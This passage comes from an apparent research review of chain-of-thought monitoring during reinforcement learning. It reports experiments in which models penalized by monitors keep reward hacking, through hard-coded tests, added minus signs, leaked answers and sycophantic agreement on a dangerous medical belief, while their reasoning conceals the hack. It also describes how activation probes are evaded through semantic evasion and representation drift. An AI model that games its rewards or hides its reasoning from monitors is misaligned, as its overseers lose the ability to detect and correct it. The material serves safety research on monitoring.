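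BigMath gives firmer evidence of low recall without a penalty. Almost every output in the final task-only runs was a hack, so recall falls within a narrow range of 31 to 32%. On one geometry problem, where the correct answer was 1, the monitor flagged a rollout whose reasoning referred to a preference for negative numbers before the model answered −2. In another rollout, the reasoning went through the areas of the triangles without mentioning the sign, and the model answered −1. The monitor judged that attempt to be genuine.

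The nature of the hack probably explains much of this. Adding a minus sign takes no planning, so the model can write ordinary mathematical reasoning and add the sign at the end. In one run with the monitor reward, the model reached the correct answer of 285714 in its reasoning and then submitted −285714. The correct answer would have earned the same reward, which suggests that the model was adding the sign out of habit. A monitor that reads only the reasoning has little evidence of such a hack, especially since its instructions for BigMath mentioned "shortcuts" in general but not negative answers.

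There is good evidence that the monitor missed most hacks on BigMath and Lean without a penalty. It is less certain whether it had once caught a larger share, because accuracy alone can't show that. On BigMath, the penalty clearly reduced recall further, from about 32% to at most 7%, with the same monitor and nearly equal hack rates. On Lean, recall was already too low to fall much.

### More complete reasoning, fewer detected hacks

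Anwar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, score the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is how completely it contains the steps that lead to the output. Legibility was at least 3.9 in every setting. On MBPP and BigMath, coverage was much higher with the monitor reward than without it. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation of the results above, which is that a penalty makes the model leave things out, so that the monitor has less to read.

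| Coverage (0 to 4) | Task only | Task and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.810 | 1.665 |
| BigMath | 2.126 | 3.267 |
| Lean 4 | 0.978 | 0.965 |

Part of the increase in coverage on MBPP has an innocent explanation, because the penalized models wrote more honest programs and reasoning about an honest program is likely to cover more of it. A change in the proportions of hacks and non-hacks doesn't seem to explain the whole increase, since if each group had kept the same average coverage, non-hacks would have to average about 4.3 on a scale that ends at 4. But the hack rate varied so much between runs that it could account for most of the increase, and perhaps all of it.

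This explanation doesn't work for BigMath. Hacks made up at least 97% of outputs both with and without the penalty, so the small change in proportions could account for less than 0.1 of the 1.14 increase in the score. The reasoning that accompanied hacks must have scored higher. It contained more of the mathematics that raises a judge's score, while the monitor caught fewer of the hacks.

The reward helps explain why. On BigMath, the monitor was instructed to check whether the reasoning was logical and went step by step. On MBPP, it was instructed to treat the absence of a general solution as a sign of hacking, and the reward was higher for acceptable reasoning than for none. These incentives encourage a model to write a fuller account of a legitimate solution, whether or not its output follows that account. On MBPP, the penalized models also wrote the longest responses of any setting. Developers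 can't rely on short or thin reasoning as a warning sign of obfuscation.

The task-only models on MBPP had the opposite combination of low coverage and high recall. A remark that only two cases need handling, so the results can be hard-coded, explains almost nothing about the program, but it is enough for this monitor to detect the hack. Recall depends on whether the reasoning includes the specific fact that reveals the hack, so a monitor can miss the hack in a trace that covers every step of the derivation of 285714 and omits only the minus sign.

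Another possible explanation is that the penalty weakens the connection between reasoning and output in general. Anwar and colleagues tracked an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning helps predict the output beyond what the prompt reveals. They write that the estimate deteriorated further with the monitor reward on all three tasks. Their final averages support this only on BigMath, where the estimate was −0.160 with the monitor and −0.116 without it. The estimate was higher with the monitor on both MBPP (0.004 versus 0.002) and Lean (0.023 versus 0.019).

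The clearest case is MBPP, where the monitor caught more than 90% of the task-only model's hacks but few of the penalized model's, even though the task-only model's estimated mutual information was slightly lower. A generally weaker connection between reasoning and output can't explain that difference. The penalty seems to have changed what the model wrote about rather than how much its reasoning revealed overall. Adding a reward for mutual information did keep hacking down and accuracy much higher, so the measure may still be useful as a training signal.

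### Other models and other monitors

The basic result held for every other model whose training was stable enough to compare. On MBPP, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarly sized SmolLM3, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. All three ended up hacking both with and without the monitor reward. On BigMath, the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model also hacked heavily under both rewards, though the Qwen model became unstable after about 800 steps with the monitor reward. SmolLM3 couldn't follow the required format well enough to give a result.

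On MBPP, Anwar and colleagues replaced the Qwen monitor with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which seemed stricter and rejected some plausible reasoning that Qwen accepted. Hacking took longer to appear, but the runs still ended with hard-coded programs accompanied by reasonable-looking reasoning.

BigMath is the main exception to the pattern. With the Llama monitor and its rewritten instructions, hacking stayed low in two of the three penalized runs, and they gave correct answers about as often as the runs with the correct reward. By the end of the third run, the model hacked almost every time and the monitor's accuracy had collapsed.

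The monitor was a different model and its new instructions described the negative-answer loophole, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. The instructions were tuned on 1,000 saved rollouts, half of them known hacks from a task-only run. A developer could copy that procedure only after discovering the hack by some other means.

The better-informed monitor probably did not remove the incentive to evade it. It was instructed to flag only reasoning with clear evidence of exploitation and to accept any genuine attempt at the mathematics, even a flawed one. A hack accompanied by ordinary mathematical reasoning would therefore normally have passed in all three runs and earned the full reward. A more likely explanation is that two of the runs rarely or never sampled such hacks early on, when GRPO could have reinforced them, and that honest solutions took over in the meantime. Anwar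 and colleagues similarly suggest that hacks were harder for the model to find under this monitor. If so, longer training or a different seed could have changed the result.

They also tested a more lenient version of the MBPP monitor's instructions, which left out the question about a general solution, and overall performance stayed about the same. But all of those runs used the 3-billion-parameter model and included the mutual-information reward, so they don't show how a more lenient monitor would affect an ordinary penalized run.

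### Small models, an equal monitor and seeded hacks

The largest model in these penalty experiments has 12 billion parameters, and it isn't obvious which way a larger model would change the results. A more capable model solves more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from hacking. But it may come across unstated hacks sooner, or carry out more complicated ones without planning them in writing.

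A more specific weakness is the monitor's limited ability. Developers can use a monitor stronger than the model being trained, but these experiments provide little evidence about how such a monitor would perform. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although their judges read outputs rather than reasoning. A stronger monitor would probably still lose some recall on a task like BigMath, where the reasoning may contain no trace of the added minus sign.

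Seeding alone didn't cause the low recall on MBPP, though it may have exaggerated the effect by making evasion easier once the penalty rewarded it. Fine-tuning on hacks without any reasoning might have taught the model to write them regardless of its reasoning. But the task-only runs began with the same fine-tuning, and their recall was still at least 92% after 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning. The Lean runs had no such fine-tuning and no hints about the loophole, yet they ended with the lowest recall. Wong and colleagues also found that most runs with a simple judge penalty ended in hacking without any seeding.

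The model had unusual freedom over what it wrote on these tasks because neither hack depended on its reasoning. On MBPP, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 69.4% of the problems at the first attempt with reasoning and 68.4% without it. Reasoning helped more on BigMath, raising the share of problems solved within four attempts from 16% to 34%, but the hack there was to submit a negative number, which requires no mathematics. The model could therefore rewrite its reasoning with almost no loss of task reward.

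Three runs per setting are enough to show that recall can collapse under a penalty, but too few to estimate how often it will. Caution is warranted because outcomes differed among the three BigMath runs with the Llama monitor, and in Zhou and Tao's separate MBPP experiment, the random seed alone determined whether hacking was moderate or nearly total.

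## Detecting hacks from activations when the reasoning no longer shows them

A model that leaves a hack out of its reasoning still has to compute the hard-coded program it writes, so its activations may contain evidence that a text monitor misses. In the MBPP experiments of Anwar and colleagues, a text monitor caught only 1.4% of one penalized model's hacks. Several groups have looked for evidence in the activations with probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, which Cundy and Gleave used as lie detectors. So far, probes seem able to find hacks after a text monitor has failed, but results are mixed on whether they keep working when training penalizes the model based on the probes' own scores.

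### A task with no honest way to earn the reward

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reproduces obfuscation on open models in two environments with deliberate loopholes. One uses MBPP problems, which the model can solve honestly. In the other, Largest Island, only a hack can earn the reward. Models trained on a joint task and monitor reward learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to hack. Linear probes on activations from the reasoning kept a high recall after the monitor stopped detecting the hacks.

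The abstract doesn't name the models or give recall figures for the monitor or the probes. It also gives no false-positive rate, without which "high recall" is hard to interpret. It doesn't state whether the same probes worked throughout training or had to be refitted on obfuscated rollouts. Refitting would require new ground-truth labels for the hacks that the monitor misses.

Largest Island shows that a model can find hacks the monitor doesn't flag, but not whether the penalty would otherwise have corrected the model. An honest attempt can't succeed there, so $p = 0$ and honesty earns more reward than hacking only if $\lambda(r - f) > 1$, which even a perfect monitor can't achieve at $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a monitor that flags every stated hack, the model can earn a positive reward only by hacking with clean reasoning. That behavior is therefore weak evidence of what the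 model would do if honest work could also succeed, as it can in the MBPP environment.

The missing honest option also makes the probe result harder to interpret. If every success is a hack, a probe that detects only whether an attempt will succeed can look like an excellent hack detector. MBPP is a better test because it also has honest successes, which the probe must not flag.

### How a linear probe works

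As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each one. To train a probe, a researcher collects rollouts, labels them as hacks or non-hacks using hidden tests, and records the activations at a chosen layer. One simple method averages them over the tokens of the reasoning, which gives a single vector $x$ for each rollout. The probe then computes a score between 0 and 1:

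$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training the probe adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that hacks score close to 1 and non-hacks close to 0. The language model doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on problems left out of its training and chooses a threshold for flagging, as with a text monitor.

A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't do much computation of its own. If it has high recall and a low false-positive rate on new problems, the activations must already contain information that separates hacks from other rollouts. When a text monitor misses those same hacks, the activations still contain this information even though the reasoning no longer shows the evidence the monitor relied on.

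### What the score means

A probe can detect hacks even if the model doesn't represent them as wrongdoing. Training the probe picks out whatever pattern in the activations best separates examples labeled as hacks from the rest, and that pattern may have more to do with whether a program will pass its tests, or with how the program looks, than with wrongdoing.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *HACKTRACE* how strongly the choice of label matters. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition programming problems, some of which let the model edit the visible tests. They then trained probes on two definitions of a hack. One included every attempted shortcut, and the other only those that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

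AUC, the measure used to compare the probes, is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On problems with editable tests, a probe trained on successful shortcuts had an AUC of 0.88 for detecting them. Its AUC for all attempted shortcuts, successful or not, was only 0.15, so it usually scored an attempted shortcut below an honest attempt at the same problem. Most of the attempted shortcuts had failed, and failed shortcuts were negatives in the probe's training. The same kind of probe trained on all attempts reached 0.99.

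The prompts are another reason not to equate a high probe score with a sense of wrongdoing. When the tests were read-only, the user told the model in the prompt that a program which recognized the example inputs and printed the expected outputs would count as success, so hard-coding was allowed. Without that permission, the hack rate on these problems fell from 22% to 0.9%. The probes still found 70 to 87% of the 37 remaining hacks while flagging at most 0.4% of honest attempts, so they had learned more than the effect of the permissive prompt.

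Probes may also rely on the same words as a text monitor. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that the probes' AUC fell by 8 to 38 percentage points after researchers removed text revealing the behavior. On models trained not to put the behavior into words, probes for sandbagging had an AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. This is a serious concern for detecting hacks in obfuscated reasoning, because obfuscation removes the revealing text.

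Hard-coded programs may be easier to detect than sandbagging. Jiang and colleagues tested one of their probes on 2,132 solutions that contained none of a list of telltale words such as "hardcode" and "expected". Its AUC was 0.98, almost the same as on the full set. But these solutions weren't free of textual evidence, because a hard-coded program still has to contain the answers, whereas a sandbagging model may leave only a wrong answer.

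### Putting the probe in the reward

In most of these tests, the model had no incentive to lower a probe's score. Penalizing high probe scores during training creates that incentive, and Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways the score can then fall. In semantic evasion, the model produces outputs that the probe would have missed even before training. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the same output gets a lower score. To distinguish the two, Wong and colleagues run the trained model's outputs through both the original and the trained model and apply the same probe to each. A low score on the original model's activations indicates semantic evasion. The difference between the two scores, called representation drift, measures how far the activations have moved relative to the probe.

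It isn't obvious that an ordinary penalty should cause drift, because all rollouts in a GRPO group come from the same model, so differences in their probe scores come from differences in the text. If the probe's score is instead part of the loss function, the training algorithm can directly calculate weight changes that lower the score of the same text.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues tried both approaches in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), using deception probes and coding problems where a model could hard-code test answers. Wong and colleagues summarize the outcome as either honesty or obfuscation aimed at the monitor. According to them, activations in that study shifted when the probe was part of the loss function. Their own experiments found that a reward penalty is enough to shift activations, which contradicts the earlier work.

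Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the MBPP environment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in it, with ten random seeds per setting. The model saw one test for each problem and earned a reward for passing it, minus a small penalty for long code. In the penalized runs, the researchers also subtracted ten times the score of a self-report probe. After the model's solution, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then applied the probe to the activations at the end of that answer. Because the researchers supplied the answer, the probe doesn't depend on the model confessing.

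| Result after 120 steps | No penalty | Probe penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Runs classed as honest | 1 | 7 |
| Runs that collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Average share of problems passing all tests | 1.2% | 28.5% |

They counted a run as hacking if its pass rate on the visible test exceeded its pass rate on all tests by more than 30 percentage points, and as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. Without the collapsed category, a model that solves nothing would be classed as honest, because its two pass rates would be equal. Even the one unpenalized run classed as honest passed the visible test on only 8% of problems and passed all tests on none.

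If the penalty had no effect, a difference as large as seven honest runs against one would occur only about 2% of the time. The rise in the share of problems solved shows that the penalty didn't just stop the model from producing code. But one penalized run still passed the visible test on 92% of problems and all tests on only 7%. The results don't include probe scores for these runs, so it isn't clear whether the probe missed that run's hacks or flagged them without stopping them.

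### Activations that move away from the probe

Wong and colleagues found both kinds of evasion when they trained Qwen3-4B on harder programming problems with a probe penalty. In every such run with their standard probe, semantic evasion came first, and representation drift followed once hacking was common. The drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe flagged outputs that scored above 0.48, so a drift of that size would lower a score of 0.70 to 0.46, just below the threshold.

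The order makes sense given how weak this probe was. It was trained on deception in general rather than on this task, and on held-out coding outputs it caught 51% of hacks and flagged about 10% of non-hacks. The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct solution, so $\lambda(r - f)$ was about 0.41. When hacking began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so $\lambda(r - f)$ would have had to exceed 0.65 for them to earn more reward than hacks. Hacking therefore already earned more reward than honest attempts before the activations changed.

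A second probe, trained on hacks from three unpenalized runs in the same environment, caught about 92% of hacks with a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. This raises $\lambda(r - f)$ to about 0.87, and the penalty did suppress hacking. There was no drift when the researchers repeated the three runs that supplied the probe's training data. With new random seeds, the average drift was −0.32, though hacking stayed suppressed.

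Drift alone therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding hacks. In another run, a probe with a very low threshold flagged about 60% of rollouts at first, although none were hacks. Over 400 steps the activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, which made it more accurate on those rollouts. But the probe may also have become worse at detecting any later hacks.

The drift was mostly local. With the probe at layer 22, scores from similar probes also fell at layer 18, but not at layer 9 or in the later layers. A second probe elsewhere in the model might therefore detect hacks that the first one misses, at least if its score isn't part of the reward. Another option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which removes the effect of drift because the copy's activations can't change. However, this requires an extra forward pass and doesn't address semantic evasion.

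### Two sources for a probe penalty

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared two probes that read Qwen3-8B's activations at different points. One reads them while the model writes its solution and needs no further run of the model. The other, a self-report probe, needs a second pass over the finished files and the added question. Neither reads a separate chain of thought. Each gives a score $\psi$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests.

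They trained for 120 steps with 8 to 16 seeds in most settings and tested the models on 60 held-out problems. The table shows the share of passing solutions that a judge model classed as hacks, averaged over steps 20 to 120. In some settings, half of the training problems came with visible tests that required a wrong answer.

| Visible tests in training | $\lambda$ | No penalty | Code-generation probe | Self-report probe |
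|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10 | 85.1% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| All correct | 2 | 85.1% | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Some wrong | 10 | 81.6% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Some wrong | 1 | 81.6% | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| Some wrong | 0.5 | 81.6% | 81.3% | 52.5% |

Strong penalties from either source greatly reduced hacking and raised the share of attempts that passed honestly from about 8% to 27–29%, so the models hadn't simply stopped trying to solve the tasks. The apparent advantage of the code-generation probe at $\lambda = 2$ is less certain, because a second summary, based on four seeds instead of eight, gives a self-report figure of 2.8%.

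The problems with wrong tests are like Largest Island in that no honest solution can pass. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the code-generation probe gave passing hacks an average score of 0.88 and failing programs 0.16, so a hack earned $1 - 0.44 = 0.56$ and a failed honest attempt earned about −0.08. With the same scores and $\lambda = 10$, the rewards would be −7.8 and −1.6, and the failed honest attempt would earn more. These rewards explain why weak penalties allow hacking. They don't explain why the code-generation probe did worse than the self-report probe at $\lambda = 0.5$, and neither do Jiang and colleagues.

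The probes mostly kept their ability to recognize hacks. When the researchers extended the runs with correct tests and $\lambda = 10$ to 360 steps, the code-generation probe's AUC on the model's own passing solutions was still close to 1, and the self-report probe's was 0.93. Few hacks remained by then, so both figures rest on few cases. In a larger sample of 963 hacks from nine groups of runs, the probe used for the penalty scored 109 below 0.5. Its recall at that threshold was therefore 89%, far above that of the penalized MBPP monitor.

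These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wong and colleagues. The code-generation probe was trained on the same kinds of problems and hacks that came up during the model's training, and it caught 92% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate. The strongest penalty was also ten times the reward for passing. In the runs where a weaker, more general probe failed, the model had much more to gain from hacking.

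The activations also shifted somewhat here. Jiang and colleagues ran the same 319 solutions through the original model and 71 trained ones, and measured how the average difference in activations between hacks and honest solutions had changed. At the code tokens, the difference pointed in nearly the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. At the end of the self-report answer, the similarity was only 0.61, possibly because the model needs its activations at the code tokens to write the program, while the task doesn't depend on its activations after an added question. But the first figure averages over hundreds of tokens and the second comes from a single position, so the comparison isn't even.

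### Text monitors that failed and text monitors that held

In a further run, Jiang and colleagues measured the situation described in the workshop abstract, where a text monitor fails but a probe outside the reward still works. They based a penalty on a classifier that reads the words and word pairs in the finished files. By step 240, the classifier's AUC on the model's own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and hacks made up 46% of passing solutions in training. The classifier scored 339 of 344 hacks below 0.5, a recall of 1.5%. The code-generation probe, which had no part in the reward, flagged 96% of the same hacks. Most of these hacks came from a few seeds, so the exact figures could easily differ in a repeat.

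Reading activations accounted for only part of the advantage. Another text classifier, which checks features such as whether the program contains the expected outputs of the visible tests, gave a score above 0.5 to 89% of the hacks that the word-based classifier missed. When the researchers combined such features with checks for edited tests and used the result as the penalty, hacking stayed near 1% through step 240. A model can easily change the wording around a hard-coded answer, but it can't remove the answer and still pass the tests. Whether a monitor keeps working during training probably depends more on whether it checks for something the hack requires than on whether it reads text or activations.

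Low hacking and a working probe don't guarantee a useful model. In the longer runs at $\lambda = 10$ with correct tests, the self-report penalty drove hacking to zero, but by step 360 only 2% of attempts passed honestly, and 90% ended with an empty solution file. Under the code-generation penalty, 22% still passed honestly. Late in the first 120 steps, the self-report penalty already averaged 1.99 on honest passing solutions, more than the reward of 1 for passing, so writing nothing could get a higher reward than solving the problem. Imperfect training labels, which had missed 8,413 shortcuts, seem to have contributed. After the researchers trained a new self-report probe on corrected labels, honest passes averaged 26% over steps 260 to 360.

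## Questions with leaked answers: concealment on tasks never penalized

A developer can penalize reasoning only on the tasks used in training, but the model will later be given many others. Experiments published in May 2026 suggest that the penalty can make a monitor less effective on those tasks too. Qwen models stopped mentioning hacks on kinds of question that were not used in their training, even when the penalty applied only to the text after their reasoning.

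### Rewarding the answer that a leak favors

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained leaked information between a pair of tags. They told the model in a system prompt to ignore this information, but rewarded the model for choosing the answer that the leak favored.

| Task | Leaked information | Answer that earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
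| Leaked scores | A grader's scores for the options, which are wrong | The option that the scores favor |
| Factual sycophancy | The user's own belief | The option that agrees with the user |
| Code selection | A narrow set of tests | An incorrect function that passes them |
| Corrupt choices | A benefit to the user | The morally corrupt option |

After its reasoning, the model wrote a short summary for the user. A second language model, the overseer, lowered the reward if the text it read revealed the hack. In some runs the overseer read only the reasoning, and in others only the summary. Smaller parts of the reward depended on format, such as the lengths of the reasoning and the summary.

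Each run trained on three of the four tasks and left out the fourth for testing. To limit side effects, the training data also included 800 ordinary questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. No run trained on a fifth task, in which a user states a false and dangerous medical belief and the hack is to agree. The researchers trained with four random seeds.

These tasks gave the model almost no reason to be honest. When the leak favors a wrong answer, an honest attempt earns the task reward only if it reaches that answer by mistake. The Largest Island environment was similar, since only a hack could succeed there. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a penalty can deter hacking, and are better suited to measuring how far concealment of hacking spreads.

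### Silence on a task left out of training

Models trained with the penalty on reasoning hacked the training tasks at close to the maximum rate, while the overseer flagged almost none of their reasoning. They still hacked on the task left out of training and on the medical task, and the overseer again flagged almost nothing.

For this to happen, both the hacking and the habit of not mentioning it had to carry over to new tasks. If only the hacking had carried over, the model would have mentioned the leak in its reasoning and the overseer would have flagged it. If neither had carried over, there would have been few flags, but only because the model rarely hacked.

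Earlier work had already provided good evidence that hacking itself spreads to new tasks. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), which supplied the original versions of the four tasks, describes an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each of 15 rounds, the model produced five answers per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward. Afterwards it hacked 2.6 times as often, on average, on four tasks it hadn't trained on. The increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points across those tasks.

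That model also reasoned in a scratchpad, which the reward ignored. After training, its reasoning referred more often to what the other person believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. The evidence of hacking became more visible as hacking spread. The 2024 experiment used a different model and training method, so it isn't a proper control for the Qwen runs, but it shows that hacking can spread to new tasks and remain visible in the reasoning.

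The reasoning that escaped the overseer varied. Some of it expressed so much uncertainty about the question that the hacked answer looked like a guess. Some was barely related to the question, and some read like ordinary work on the problem. Searching for a single style would therefore miss many of the hacks.

The researchers plotted the clearest example from four runs, so the plots can't be used to estimate how often concealment spreads. If it spread in only a quarter of runs, the clearest of four would still show it about 68% of the time. The plots are still good evidence that concealment can spread, and the researchers found this in both model sizes.

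The medical task also resembles a training task in three of the four splits. Like factual sycophancy, which those splits trained on, it rewards agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For them, the medical task changes the subject and the stakes but keeps the same kind of hack. Only the split that left out factual sycophancy tests whether silence learned on other kinds of hack extends to agreement with a user's dangerous belief.

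Another possibility is that the models had learned a rule about the tags, such as never mentioning anything between them. To test this, the researchers removed the tags and wrote the leaked information into the question as ordinary prose. With Qwen3-8B and a penalty on reasoning, concealment still carried over when the left-out task was code selection or leaked scores, though less strongly. It didn't carry over when the left-out task was factual sycophancy, and the results diverged when it was corrupt choices. A rule about the tags therefore can't explain all of the concealment, but it could explain much of it, since concealment carried over in only two of the four splits.

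### When a detection rate equals recall

Rather than recall, the researchers report a detection rate, which is the share of all reasoning that the overseer flags. In terms of the hack rate $h$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, it is the total number of flags divided by the number of rollouts:

$$\text{detection rate} = h\,r + (1-h)\,f$$

If every output is a hack, $h$ is 1 and the detection rate equals recall. Hacking was close to its maximum on the training tasks, so the two must be nearly the same there.

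On other tasks they can differ a lot. Flagged hacks can't outnumber all flags, so recall is at most the detection rate divided by the hack rate. Suppose the overseer flags 2% of the reasoning:

| Hack rate | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |

The detection rate on a left-out task is informative only alongside the hack rate on the same task. A detection rate of 2% is clear evidence of very low recall if the hack rate is 50%, but if the hack rate is 5%, it is compatible with a monitor that catches two hacks in five.

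Like accuracy, the detection rate can change just because hacks become more common. In the plotted runs, the monitor raised fewer flags as hacking rose. This could happen at constant recall if the monitor flagged honest reasoning more often than hacks. The starting rates matter because a monitor that flagged most hacks at first and almost none at the end must have lost recall.

A model that ignores the leak but gets a question wrong will sometimes choose the leaked answer by chance, and this will be counted as a hack. If the model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly, it will choose a given wrong option 10% of the time. Its reasoning in these cases will contain no sign of a hack because there was none. These chance matches hardly matter when nearly all answers follow the leak, but they could account for much of an apparent monitoring failure when the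 hack rate is 15%.

### A penalty that never touches the reasoning

In the other set of runs, the overseer read only the summary, so the model could mention the leak in its reasoning without a direct penalty. It still stopped mentioning the leak as hacking increased, on left-out tasks as well as on the medical one. In one medical example, the model expressed uncertainty about basic first aid for burns, then chose the user's preferred essential oils over the correct treatment.

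This is an effect of output supervision, which rewards or penalizes a model based only on its final answer and the text around it. Drori and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 on tasks that were part of training. The May 2026 experiments extend the finding to new tasks, and the researchers credit Drori and colleagues with two possible explanations, called parametric and conditional spillover.

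Yan and Hewitt list parametric spillover among the threats to monitoring and attribute it to one model producing both the chain of thought and the graded output. Because the model uses the same weights for both, penalizing summaries that mention a leak can also make such mentions less likely in the reasoning, much as a habit learned on one task can spread to another.

Conditional spillover depends on the model writing its summary after its reasoning, with that reasoning in context. The summary is more likely to mention the leak if the reasoning has just discussed it. Reasoning that doesn't mention the leak therefore earns more reward on average, even though the overseer never reads the reasoning.

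A small calculation, again made for this reference, shows how strong this pressure can be. Let $a$ be the chance that the summary reveals the hack when the reasoning does, and $b$ the chance that it reveals the hack when the reasoning doesn't. If every rollout is a successful hack and the overseer flags every revealing summary, revealing reasoning earns $1 - \lambda a$ on average and clean reasoning earns $1 - \lambda b$. The advantage of clean reasoning is

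$$\lambda(a - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, a rollout with clean reasoning receives a reward of 0.9, and one with revealing reasoning receives 0.4. Since GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, this difference affects the reasoning as well as the summary.

This pressure fades if the model learns to write a clean summary even after reasoning that reveals the hack, because $a$ then falls toward $b$. At $a = 0.15$, the difference in average reward is only 0.05. The reasoning will change less if the model learns to write such summaries before it learns to leave the hack out of its reasoning.

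The results fit both explanations. Applying the summary penalty only to the summary's tokens could separate them. That would remove conditional spillover, since the reasoning would no longer get credit for a clean summary. Parametric spillover would remain because the weights are still shared.

Parametric spillover in commercial models has some informal support. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. He suspects that ordinary training is largely responsible, because Anthropic's models don't separate thinking sharply from output and sometimes think in the output. Penalizing such a model's outputs partly penalizes its reasoning too. But this is an outsider's guess about training that Anthropic hasn't fully described.

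Greenblatt also expects such pressure to change mainly how readily a model writes down reasoning it doesn't need, rather than its ability to work without that reasoning. The leaked-answer tasks are an easy case because a model can choose the option a leak favors without writing any reasoning. The models could therefore stop mentioning the leak without losing task reward.

A more serious problem is that comparing the two sets of runs can't show how much of the silence is due to the penalty, since both had one. The comparison also can't show which penalty location does more damage, because the researchers made the summary penalty stricter to imitate the heavier pressure developers usually put on final outputs.

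Task reward alone can also leave a monitor with little to find, as it did in Yan and Hewitt's runs. Their prompts, like the leaked-answer prompts, gave instructions that contradicted the reward. When the prompt set a word limit and the reward favored exceeding it, their models wrote up to three times the limit while the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within it. A system prompt that forbids using a leak could likewise produce reasoning that follows the instruction and answers that use the leak anyway. In the 2024 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, the reasoning became more revealing without a penalty. Determining which result applies here would require task-only runs on the leaked-answer questions with the same overseer.

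### Advice to penalize only outputs

Researchers commonly advise developers to leave the chain of thought alone and apply rewards and penalties to outputs. The reason for leaving the chain of thought alone still holds. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalizing particular content in the reasoning pushes models to hide bad intentions rather than change their behavior. The leaked-answer runs with a penalty on reasoning are consistent with this warning, although the measurements cover what the models wrote, not what they intended.

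If a penalty on summaries can also remove evidence of hacks from the reasoning, a monitor may still miss hacks even when the developer never shows a grader the chain of thought. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research calls it very plausible that spillover from outputs harms monitoring more than the small amount of accidental grading OpenAI had disclosed. It warns outside activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping graders away from reasoning, since doing so might not be enough to protect monitoring. The broader advice from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, still applies. They recommend that developers consider how their development decisions in general affect monitoring, which would include decisions about outputs.

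Output supervision can penalize different things, however, and the experiments tested an unusually harmful penalty. The overseer penalized summaries that revealed the hack, while the task reward still rewarded the hack itself, so a model could score well on both by hacking and not mentioning it. A penalty for choosing the leaked answer would also have been output supervision, but it would have discouraged the hack and given the model much less to conceal. The practical danger comes from graders that mark down an output for admitting a fault they would not otherwise have noticed. Human raters and reward models may well do this, since an answer looks worse when it admits to a shortcut. It is still unknown how often this happens in commercial training, and whether it happens often enough to change the reasoning.

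A developer who penalizes only outputs therefore still has to measure how the reasoning changes. Davies and Bearman recommend that companies publish the share of harmful behaviors that evade their monitoring system in standard tests. For a system that relies on a reasoning monitor, that share is one minus recall. They also recommend scoring how faithfully the reasoning reflects the model's actual computation, both before and after post-training, the stage that includes most reinforcement learning. Comparing these scores could reveal spillover even if no one knows which penalty caused it. As of October 2026, no leading developer published a full set of such scores. The leaked-answer results suggest that the tests should also include kinds of task absent from training, because a monitor can lose recall on those tasks even if they were never penalized.

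## Penalized words in reasoning the model needs

A model can carry out some hacks, such as choosing a leaked answer or hard-coding two visible tests, without writing any reasoning. But if a hack takes many steps to work out, a model that stops writing down the steps may no longer manage it. How much a penalty can hide from a monitor therefore depends on what happens to the missing reasoning.

### Omitted, internal and reworded reasoning

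A monitor may miss a hack for one of three reasons. The model may have omitted the reasoning because it didn't need any. It may have reasoned internally while producing other text. Or it may have written its reasoning in a form the monitor doesn't recognize. The model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer only in the third case.

Experimenters can test how a model uses its written reasoning by deleting or changing the text. If the model does just as well after they delete the reasoning, it didn't need the text. If it needs some text but any other tokens work as well, the useful computation happens inside the model. If changing particular words changes the answer, those words carry information the model uses.

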